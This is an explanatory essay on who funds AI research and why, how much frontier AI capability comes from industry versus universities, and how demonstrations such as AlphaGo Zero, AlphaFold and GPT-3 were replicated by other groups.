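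The biochemist Terence Kealey argues that governments needn't fund science at all, because industry and philanthropy would fund enough of it. Private money paid for both DeepMind and the early OpenAI, which might seem to support him. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that drug companies pay for their own development but rely heavily on publicly funded findings. The same reply applies to MuZero, which grew out of a field that public money had supported for decades.

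Hobbyists give their own time and expect only enjoyment, skill and reputation in return. After DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, volunteers used their home graphics cards to help train Leela Zero, a public attempt to reproduce it. Contests draw on the same motives and add a prize. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. Thousands of teams had entered, and the winning team included two engineers from Montreal who had started with no background in the subject.

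A contest costs the sponsor little because the entrants take the financial risk. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch describes how the US Army Air Corps used to buy aircraft this way. Companies built prototypes with their own money, and only the winner got a production contract. This stopped working when a new aircraft came to cost more than any company could afford to lose. AI contests face the same limit, since few people will risk a large computing bill on a prize.

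### DeepMind's losses and profits

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. In 2019 DeepMind's loss and its turnover, most of which came from its owner, Alphabet, added up to about £742 million ($950 million), under 3% of Alphabet's net profit of $34.3 billion that year. Alphabet could therefore treat DeepMind as Arrow's theory suggests, as one of many uncertain projects whose failure it could afford.

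DeepMind first made a profit in 2020, when it earned £43.8 million on turnover of £826 million. In 2024 it made £174 million after tax on turnover of £1.33 billion. That turnover came mainly from other parts of Alphabet, so the profits aren't evidence that the research had begun to pay for itself.

OpenAI's London subsidiary shows that such profits can mean little. According to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), it made £20.3 million after tax in 2025 on a turnover of £293 million. The OpenAI group meanwhile spent about $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion. The American parent repays the subsidiary's costs plus a margin, so the subsidiary can earn more by spending more. DeepMind's profits probably arise in a similar way. Arrow describes cost-plus contracts like these as a form of insurance, in which the buyer takes on the risk that the work will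 cost too much.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI is the clearest case of a laboratory that changed its structure because of the cost of its work. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a non-profit in December 2015, and said it could focus on benefiting humanity because it did not need to earn a return. The founders and other backers pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

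Some of OpenAI's early staff accepted less money to work there. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, said he had turned down offers of two to three times his market value. But working for a non-profit didn't necessarily mean low pay. OpenAI's tax filing for 2016 lists $1.9 million for Ilya Sutskever, its research director.

Computing was the bigger difficulty. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its budget. DeepMind's total expenses that year were about $442 million. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company controlled by the non-profit, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

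In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation still has formal control through its right to appoint the board, but investors with uncapped returns now own most of the company.

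OpenAI's stated mission stayed much the same throughout, so it does little to explain why OpenAI did any particular piece of research. The funding is more informative, because donors in 2015 could expect no financial return, while investors in 2025 expected one.

### DeepSeek and Meta

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funds DeepSeek, which the fund's co-founder Liang Wenfeng started in 2023. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls cut off the supply, so DeepSeek began with equipment that few universities could match. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek had no immediate plans to raise outside money and that its problem was access to chips. He described releasing models openly as a matter of culture more than commerce, and as a way to earn respect and attract talent.

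His explanation fits two entries in the table, prestige and recruitment, but it comes from interviews, not published accounts. DeepSeek also sells access to its models, so it isn't a purely scientific venture. The often-quoted cost of about $5.6 million for training its V3 model covers only the final run, at assumed rental prices. It excludes the earlier research and failed experiments, which a patient owner makes possible.

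Meta, then called Facebook, set up its basic research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who kept his university post. The laboratory published freely and gave away PyTorch, software that much of the field now uses to build neural networks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared a newly recruited group that was building its next large models. LeCun left soon afterwards to start a company. Meta could still afford to fund research, since it put over $70 billion into data centres and other capital spending that year.

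The cuts resemble an older pattern. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) traces the rise and decline of the large corporate laboratory. Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T, employed 15,000 people at its peak in the late 1960s. Basic and applied research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20% in 2015, and the rest went to development. Arora and colleagues suggest that universities first helped these laboratories by training their scientists, then undermined them by producing start-ups whose inventions large firms could buy. Google's purchase of DeepMind began in the way they describe, but Google then paid for years of further research, which their account doesn't predict.

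### What changes when AI earns money

Large revenue from AI changes two numbers in the example. A better method is now worth more to the firm, so the direct benefit might rise from 6 to 12. But rivals can do more damage with a published result, so the loss from publishing might rise from 1 to 5. Publishing then yields 13 and secrecy yields 16, while the research still costs 10. The firm has a stronger reason to do the research but now prefers to keep it secret. The theory therefore predicts more research in total, more of it close to products, and fewer public demonstrations.

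Arrow's paper also shows that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, because the invention partly replaces profits the monopolist already has. If a monopolist earns 50 and would earn 60 with the invention, it gains 10, whereas a newcomer who took the whole market would gain 60. This may be one reason why Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 but OpenAI was first to build a hugely popular chatbot with it. Google also had a reputation to lose if a chatbot made things up. Once ChatGPT existed, Google could no longer count on keeping its existing profits, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain to speed up its work.

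Google's later behaviour mostly fits the prediction. In 2026 it moved control of its AI work from London to California. insider.gr's *Google*, relaying a Financial Times report, says the aim was to shift from a culture of scientific research to a business built on AI products. Demis Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the AI unit and the Gemini models. By November, Kavukcuoglu was saying that using AI to help improve AI had made Gemini more competitive with OpenAI and Anthropic (Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026).

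The sums have also become too large to fit Arrow's idea of a firm that insures itself. InfoCity's *Годовая выручка Google впервые превысила $400 млрд* (2026) gives Alphabet's 2025 net profit as $132 billion, on revenue of $402.8 billion. In February 2026 Alphabet planned capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, and banker.bg's *Google планира да удвои разходите си за технологии за изкуствен интелект* (2026) reports that most of it would go to DeepMind and cloud computing. Much of this equipment serves paying customers and will last for years, so the total isn't a research budget. Even so, a company can much more easily ignore the commercial prospects of a project that costs 3% of its profit than those of one that costs more than its whole profit.

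Other evidence fits less well. DeepSeek published its R1 model and the method behind it in 2025, when it had customers to lose. Publishing may have helped it more than it would help a market leader, because a company trying to catch up has fewer secrets worth keeping and needs attention more. Google researchers were still publishing demonstrations with no obvious product, such as Dreamer 4. And Meta made its cuts after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many users, so the cuts may have been a response to that failure more than to a general change in incentives.

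### Motive and means

Many people have wanted to build a program that learns a game without being given the rules, but very few had a thousand of Google's chips to train it on. Oh and colleagues at Michigan had much the same idea two years before MuZero, and similar scientific reasons for pursuing it. DeepMind's advantages were its chips and a team that had already built AlphaZero, and these explain why the Go result came from London better than its motives do.

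Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar argument about the field as a whole. They say private firms now do the most advanced work because it requires so much data, computing power and talent. Their main example is the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, half of which went to Hassabis and John Jumper for their work at DeepMind on predicting protein structures. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, so the prize also shows that universities could still do outstanding work in the same area.

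Talent has become almost as expensive as computing. OpenAI's London subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each. Almost two-thirds of that was in shares, and a few very highly paid researchers probably pull up the average. An NSF institute's $4 million a year would pay for about one such employee. Even if Stern's 25% discount applied to AI researchers, it would be far too small to close this gap, so a university can compete only for people who care a great deal about what else it offers.

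When a demonstration is cheap, access to money explains less about who does it. Many people could have afforded the computing for Ha and Schmidhuber's world model or for the first human-preference experiments, so these researchers stood out by having the idea and wanting to try it.

Only a few organisations had the computing power and talent for this research, and which of them spent money on Go depended on the interests of the people running them. Amazon could have afforded a laboratory like DeepMind throughout the 2010s, but it produced no comparable series of game-playing programs. DeepMind's founders already wanted to build general AI before Google bought the company, and they chose games as a place to test it.

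## How much of today's AI capability came from outside commercial development?

Measured by finished systems, very little of today's AI capability came from outside commercial development. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a list of notable AI models, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) sorts by sector. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies made 87, universities made 1, and companies and universities together made 5. Industry's share was 60% in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

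Universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 12.4% for government institutions, 11.5% for companies and 4.6% for non-profits. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number written by companies alone fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024.

Epoch's staff choose the notable models by hand, looking for systems that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list doesn't cover every model. State-of-the-art training has become so expensive that the list largely reflects who can pay for it. A count of papers, by contrast, gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as one that nobody ever used.

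The figures for papers are also less reliable than they look. The 2025 edition put the universities' share at 84.9% for 2023, and a real drop of 17 percentage points in one year is very unlikely. Both editions leave out papers whose authors the database couldn't place. The share of papers with no known country rose from about 21% to 39% between the two editions, which Stanford HAI says is probably due to a change in the database's coverage.

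The fall in industry's most-cited papers is probably real, but the figures of 19 and 6 exclude everything that companies wrote with universities. With those joint papers included, companies helped write 54 of the top 100 in 2022 and at least 32 in 2023. In 2024 Google researchers alone appeared on seven of the top 100, one more than the 6 counted for all of industry. Stanford HAI suggests that companies now publish less often and disclose less when they do. If so, the fall shows that companies share fewer of their methods, though they may be inventing as many as before.

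### The methods inside two open models

A better approach is to list the methods used in a working system and find out who invented each one. Barnett (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether limits on computing power would slow the invention of new methods. He chose these two models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their makers had described the training in detail.

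He found 36 innovations in pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. For each one he went back to the original paper, added up the operations used in all its experiments, estimated the speed of the hardware, and recorded whether the work came from industry or academia. He marked 29 as industrial and these 7 as academic:

| Innovation | First published | What it does | Operations used (FLOP) |
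|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a graphics chip | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits rare words into common fragments | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts the network's parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up a central calculation by moving less data in and out of memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
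| Context parallelism | 2023 | Divides a long text among many chips | 9.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Saves the best text for the end of training | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Universities supplied 19% of the innovations, counting each equally. Their share was highest in preparing text, where they supplied two of the four innovations. They supplied neither of the two sets of experiments on how to allocate computation as models grow, and only one of the nine methods for spreading training over many chips. That method, context parallelism, came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that used hardware equivalent to about 400 Nvidia H100 chips. Few universities own that much hardware, so an innovation credited to a university may have been developed on someone else's computers.

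Most of the experiments were cheap to run. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a similar share needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The transformer experiment took $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, less than a third of what RMSNorm took. It ran on one machine with eight graphics chips, and a good university department could have paid for the experiment.

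Companies ran almost all of the experiments that required the most computation. Twelve innovations took more than $10^{22}$ operations, and only one of those was academic. But companies also produced 18 of the other 24. Some of those 24 needed few operations but many chips, as one would expect of methods for running thousands of chips together. Excluding the ones known to have needed more than eight H100s leaves 17, of which universities produced 5. Computing requirements therefore explain only part of industry's lead. Another likely reason is that people who train very large models are the first to run into the problems these innovations address, and most of those people work at companies.

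The university share also seems to be shrinking. Universities supplied 4 of the 10 innovations from before 2020 and 3 of the 26 since. Over the whole period, among innovations that needed more than a trivial amount of computation, the typical amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the computation a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only about 1.3. Barnett calculates that if that growth continued until 2028, half of such innovations would take more than $10^{24}$ operations, and the typical hardware would be about 1,000 H100s.

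With only 36 cases, though, small choices about what to count can change the shares. Developers tend to use and cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek, all from 2024. Without those five, universities would have 7 out of 31, or 23%. Two ideas also appear twice. One of them, training a model to fill gaps in the middle of a text, is listed once for OpenAI, which introduced it, and once for DeepSeek, which tested it again.

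Barnett acknowledges several larger gaps. He could not include the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and including them would presumably raise industry's share. He counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his computing figures omit failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also left out training after the first stage, including all training on human preferences. Meta used Direct Preference Optimization, the Stanford group's method, at that stage of training Llama 3, so a list that covered later training would have at least one more academic entry.

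Barnett gives every innovation the same weight, which is the biggest problem with his list. The transformer counts as one entry, and so does a technique for scheduling work among chips. The list shows that later systems used all 36 innovations, but not how those systems would have performed without them. Barnett suggests that future work estimate how much computation each innovation saves.

### An earlier count that left universities out

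An earlier list, from *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), gives a very different impression. It covers 26 innovations used in at least one of the ten language models with the largest publicly documented training runs as of June 2023. Google, not counting DeepMind, was responsible for 14 of them, OpenAI for 5 and Meta for 3. Counting each model's use of an innovation separately, Google's innovations were used 55 times, OpenAI's 19 and Meta's 13.

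No university appears in the ranking because the study set out to compare companies and excluded innovations whose authors had only academic affiliations. One of the excluded innovations was Adam, the training method that AdamW modifies. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how much universities contributed.

Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that their work required judgement, and describe their choices as "somewhat arbitrary". For example, the ten models use pre-normalization, which moves a stabilising step earlier in each layer of a transformer. The survey they worked from credits the technique to a 2018 paper by Facebook researchers. Nvidia's researchers instead cite OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, while the GPT-2 paper cites earlier work on image recognition. Cottier and colleagues chose the Facebook paper because it was the first they could find that used the technique in a transformer.

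They also dropped innovations whose origin they couldn't determine. One was weight decay, which stops a network's parameters from growing too large. They could trace it as far back as 1943, to the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov's work on unstable equations. This rule is reasonable for comparing companies, but it removes the old, widely shared ideas that companies are least likely to have invented.

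### Who counts as industry?

The papers themselves are no easier to classify, because researchers often belong to both a company and a university. Cottier and colleagues credit Google with layer normalization, a 2016 technique that RMSNorm later simplified. Two of the paper's three authors, Jimmy Lei Ba and Jamie Ryan Kiros, were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, divided his time between Toronto and Google. If each author gets equal credit and Hinton's is split evenly between the two institutions, five-sixths of the credit goes to the university.

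The table applies three possible rules to layer normalization and two innovations that Barnett marks as industrial. LLM.int8() reduces the memory needed to run a large model by using less precise numbers.

| Innovation | Industrial if any author works at a company | Decided by the first author | Universities' share of the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Industrial | Academic | 5/6 |
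| Transformer | Industrial | Industrial | 1/8 |
| LLM.int8() | Industrial | Academic | 1/2 |

The transformer counts as Google's work under any rule for assigning credit. The only author who listed a university, Aidan Gomez of Toronto, did the work during a stay at Google. LLM.int8() is harder to classify. Its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who did most of the research as a visitor at Facebook. Another author held posts at both the university and Facebook, and a third was affiliated with a French university and the company Hugging Face.

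Barnett's classification also errs in the other direction, marking annealing on high-quality data as academic although the large group behind it included people from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. If one company author makes a paper industrial, the academic count falls from 7 to 6. If the first author's affiliation decides, it rises to at least 9, because LLM.int8() and ZeRO-Offload, a method for training large models on few chips, both had first authors from universities. The academic share therefore ranges from 17% to 25% or a little more, so industry leads under either rule.

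Automatic databases can list the wrong organization for a paper. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex, the database behind their publication counts and those of Stanford HAI, credited AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. A journal had reprinted the AlexNet paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The reprint was among the most cited works in their data, with 18,199 citations, so they removed it by hand.

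Even when the employer is labelled correctly, the label doesn't show why the research was done. Cottier and colleagues list reinforcement learning from human feedback as an industrial innovation, but they trace it to the 2017 backflip experiment, which was not done for a product. Nvidia's methods for dividing a network among many chips have an obvious commercial purpose, since they help to sell chips, yet Nvidia published the methods and gave the code away.

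The transformer is closer to MuZero. The company that funded it already had a translation service that might benefit, but the researchers tested the transformer on public translation tasks and published it in full. By the three tests in the first section, it was commercial in its funding, mixed in its aim and non-commercial in its release. No one has sorted all 36 innovations this way, so 29 is an upper limit on the number that companies developed with a product in mind, and the true number is probably a good deal lower.

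### One generation back

Both lists mostly begin with the transformer. In 2014, three years before the transformer appeared, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Dzmitry Bahdanau of Jacobs University in Bremen introduced its central mechanism, now known as attention. They were trying to improve translation networks, which at the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and handled long sentences badly.

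Their network instead looks back at the original sentence each time it produces a word. It gives every original word a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the network's numerical description of original word $j$, $s_{ij}$ is that word's score when the network produces word $i$ of the translation, $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight, and $c_i$ is the weighted average. If a sentence has two words with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The network learns the scoring in training, so people don't have to label which words correspond.

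The Google team kept this weighted average and removed most of the rest. Earlier translation networks usually processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer uses attention to process all the words at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. This was a large contribution, and it made today's language models practical to train. But the first transformer also used byte-pair encoding from Edinburgh, layer normalization from Toronto and Google, the Adam method from Amsterdam and Toronto, and dropout from Toronto. Most of its parts came from academia, though Barnett's list credits the whole architecture to industry.

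AlexNet contributed in a different way, by persuading many researchers and companies that large neural networks were worth pursuing. Few of its details survive in language models. Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it at the University of Toronto in under a week, on two graphics cards made for video games. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Google bought the three researchers' start-up within months, which is unusually concrete evidence of AlexNet's influence.

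Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, are missing from the two lists because both lists cover only language models. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley introduced the idea in 2015. One adds noise to a picture $x_0$ in small steps until nothing else is left, and trains a network to reverse the process. After some number of steps the picture is:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

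where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the steps go on. The network sees $x_t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon$. To make a new picture, one starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. Training the network to predict the noise was the approach of Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley, whose 2020 version first made the results look impressive. A group at the University of Munich then worked with the company Runway on the method behind Stable Diffusion, and a third party, Stability AI, paid for much of the computing.

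Tracing techniques back to the work they built on doesn't always increase the universities' share. The transformer also depends on residual connections, shortcuts that let information skip a layer, which Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2015. A Swiss research institute had published a related design some months earlier. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a type that Yann LeCun developed at Bell Labs in the late 1980s to read handwriting. He drew on earlier work from universities and from a laboratory at Japan's public broadcaster. The share credited to non-commercial research depends on how far back the tracing goes, and there is no natural place to stop.

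### Whose papers are more novel, and whose are more influential?

Another approach is to compare the research itself, using the novelty scores that Zhao and colleagues gave to papers and patents on language processing. A document's score is the share of pairs of its methods, tools, datasets and metrics that are among the 10% furthest apart in meaning.

Average novelty scores hardly differ: 0.1013 for university papers, 0.0987 for company papers and 0.1015 for joint papers. After adjustment for factors such as team size, a university paper had 23% higher odds than a company paper of being among the most novel tenth of its year. This is a small difference. If 9% of company papers reached the top tenth, just under 11% of university papers would. The result was also only marginally significant.

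The odds were 45% higher for patents, which is stronger evidence, but universities held only 470 patents, under 2% of the total. Companies combined datasets in more unusual ways than universities did, probably because they have more data. Joint papers were no more likely than company papers to be highly novel.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This may be partly because companies often release a model or program with a paper, and people who use it cite the paper. Industry-funded papers also cited recent work more and older work less than unfunded papers did, so someone who follows their citations is less likely to find the university work from a decade earlier that they build on.

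Researchers' work seems to change when they move from universities to industry. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a literature review, describes a 2025 study by Roman Jurowetzki and others that followed 143,000 AI researchers through 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. The longer researchers spent in industry after leaving a university, the less novel and less cited their papers became. Their papers were also less disruptive, meaning later researchers were less likely to cite them in place of earlier work.

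This can be true even though industry-funded papers are highly cited, because one study compares papers by funder and the other follows individuals over time. A university scientist with a company grant is industry-funded but hasn't moved to a company. The decline in people's papers after they join a company also may not mean that their work got worse, because they may be putting their best ideas into products or keeping them secret.

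The two sectors are also becoming harder to tell apart. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined the same field from 2000 to 2022 and found that university and company papers became more alike, especially after major technological changes. After those changes, universities became less dominant as a source of ideas, and knowledge flowed more evenly between the two sectors. An estimate of each sector's share of AI progress therefore describes the field less well than it would have twenty years ago, because it treats the sectors as separate.

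### Share and effect

Universities and non-profits acting alone now account for almost none of the finished systems at the frontier. About a fifth of the published pre-training methods in two leading open models of 2024 came from academia, or perhaps a quarter under more generous counting rules. The academic share of the ideas behind those methods is clearly larger, and attention, AlexNet and the first diffusion models came almost entirely from academia. Nobody has produced a defensible figure for AI capability in general, because that would require assigning a weight to every idea.

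Crediting inventions by affiliation also ignores where researchers trained. If someone invents a method at a company a year after finishing a doctorate, the employer gets all the credit. Yet almost everyone who invents methods at a company learned to do research at a university. According to AI Index figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, the share of new AI doctoral graduates who went into industry rose from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022.

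Even a perfectly measured share wouldn't show how much difference either sector made. Suppose a capability is worth 100 and needs both attention, from a university, and the transformer, from a company. Without the university's work, the world would have lost all 100, and the same is true of the company's work. These two effects add up to 200, but shares must add up to 100. Giving each side 50 is a fair convention, but it doesn't measure what would have been lost without that side's work.

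In reality, the alternative to an invention is usually the same invention at a later date. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a method that halves the computation is worth

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 3} \approx 0.63 \text{ years}$$

or about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. This is its full value if nobody else would ever have found it. If a rival would have published the same method two months later, the first group only brought the gain forward by two months. It would still get the whole entry in a list like Barnett's.

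Counts of methods may understate the importance of universities. Many company laboratories work on the same engineering problems at once, so if one had not solved them, another probably would have solved most of them soon afterwards. Diffusion models, which came from university research, attracted little attention between 2015 and 2020, which suggests that few people were close to inventing them independently. But university work can be replaceable too. Google researchers published a way to compute attention with much less memory in December 2021, five months before university researchers released FlashAttention, although Google's method was not designed for speed.

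Estimating the real effect of an invention requires knowing who else was working on it and how far they had got. Such records are scarce because a group that learns another group finished first often abandons the project and publishes nothing.

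## How does a demonstration spread once others know of it?

A demonstration can spread to other groups in four ways: through news that something is possible, through a written description of the method, through the code or the trained system, and through people who change employers.

Suppose one group has built the tic-tac-toe learner with nine unlabelled buttons, and a rival hears that it works but not how. Trying to build its own version would cost the rival 10, and success would be worth 30. If the rival used to put its chance of success at one in five, the expected value of trying was 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4. If the news raises that chance to four in five, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14, so the rival now has a reason to try.

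A paper would save a rival some failed attempts. Code would save it the programming and settle details the paper leaves vague, but the rival would still have to pay for training. The trained parameters, or weights, would save that cost too. Anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the program, even if they couldn't make another. Former employees bring knowledge that rarely gets into papers, such as which ideas failed and how to tell early that a training run is going wrong.

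### Rebuilding AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 without code or weights. Within a week, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the first version of Leela Zero, which followed the paper closely.

When AlphaGo Zero was published, people had known for 19 months that a computer could beat the best Go players. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, argue that nobody had copied the original AlphaGo because it learned from hundreds of thousands of expert games, which outsiders found hard to get. That is overstated, since the Chinese company Tencent had its own strong program by March 2017. But the open replications did begin with AlphaGo Zero, whose method is easier to copy because it needs no human data.

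The remaining obstacle was computation. According to Yuandong Tian's slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, one graphics processor (GPU) would have needed 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games used to train the smaller version of AlphaGo Zero. Leela Zero spread the work over its volunteers' computers, usually more than 500 at a time. Tian's group at Facebook used 2,000 GPUs.

The Facebook group also had to fill gaps in the papers. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo* that DeepMind had not given the constant that sets how much the search explores, or the number of past games AlphaZero kept for training. They chose 1.5 for the constant and kept 500,000 games, as AlphaGo Zero had done. In May 2018 they released the code and a trained model that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. It had also beaten Leela Zero by 980 games to 18.

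They could not have reproduced that model because they had changed the code while it was training, so they trained another from scratch with a fixed procedure. The new model was about 150 Elo points stronger, but it never fully mastered ladders, which are long forced sequences across the board that human beginners learn to read.

David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street then built KataGo, which needed much less compute. It surpassed ELF OpenGo's final model after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) puts the total at 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF OpenGo.

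One of his changes was to search thoroughly on only a quarter of the moves. At first, those moves got 600 simulations and the rest got 100, an average of 225, so KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 for every move. The extra games gave the program more final results to learn from, while it learned its policy only from the thoroughly searched moves. Another change was to have the network predict who would own each point on the board at the end, because a loss alone doesn't show which part of the board caused it.

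KataGo drew on several of the open projects. Leela Zero had started with a small network and enlarged it, and Wu did the same. Wu also took a search setting from SAI, another replication, and followed an earlier Facebook program in predicting the opponent's reply. Part of KataGo's fifty-fold reduction in computation came from knowledge of Go, so the full reduction wouldn't carry over to other problems.

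Other groups copied the method too. Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network, and PolyGames applied the approach to Hex, Othello and Havannah, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). Volunteers built a chess version of Leela, which beat its first grandmaster in April 2018 and won a cup for chess engines in February 2019. Tanksley and Wunsch think such work confirms DeepMind's results better than running DeepMind's own code would have. This seems right, because a hidden mistake in the original code can't affect a program someone else wrote from the description.

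### AlphaFold and a conference talk

In CASP, a contest held every two years, groups predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet made public. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in late 2020. DeepMind outlined the method in a talk at the conference but did not release a paper or code then.

David Baker's group at the University of Washington, whose method had come second, tried to match AlphaFold 2's accuracy. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes how the group, "in the absence of a published method", tried many ways of passing information between parts of a network. A version with one track for the protein's sequence and another for the distances between its building blocks did much better than the group's contest entry. Adding a third track for positions in space improved it further. The group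 released the resulting network, RoseTTAFold, in a preprint in June 2021. Its accuracy was close to AlphaFold 2's but did not equal it.

Within days, DeepMind said that it would publish its own paper and code, and both papers came out on 15 July. The replication may have led DeepMind to publish sooner, although its paper was already under review.

DeepMind released the weights and the code for running AlphaFold 2, but not the code for training it. The training had taken the equivalent of 100–200 GPUs for a few weeks, according to *Current progress and open challenges for applying deep learning across the biosciences*. A group led from Columbia University wrote the missing training code and called its version OpenFold. *OpenProteinSet* reports an OpenFold training run on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. On 90 test cases from the next CASP, OpenFold scored 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6,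 a difference well within the margin of error.

OpenFold was not a fully independent replication, because it was trained partly on structures predicted with AlphaFold 2's weights. Its makers couldn't afford to train a first network to predict those structures.

The training data also mattered for reasons other than copying. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* examined proteins that can take two different shapes, which required knowing whether AlphaFold 2 had been trained on both. DeepMind hadn't released its training set, so the researchers searched OpenFold's list of 132,000 protein chains and found all the ones they were studying. AlphaFold 2 had therefore probably been trained on them too.

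DeepMind was more guarded with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It offered a web server with a daily limit and published a paper with pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer can't run. More than 1,000 people signed a protest letter. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model, Chai-1, that September. In November, DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and made the weights available to academics on request. That same month, a group at MIT released Boltz-1, with training code and weights that anyone could use commercially. The MIT group estimated that AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time to train as Boltz-1.

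### GPT-3 took two years to copy

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the method in some detail, but OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' 2022 report *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and that the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 itself, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after it.

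According to Cottier, the main obstacle to copying GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial and error, with a 90% confidence interval of $15–130 million. His estimate for Meta's OPT-175B is $6 million. Newer chips explain a good deal of the difference, and Meta could also use free software from Nvidia and Microsoft for training on many chips at once. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the spread of tools and smaller models makes a large model easier to copy.

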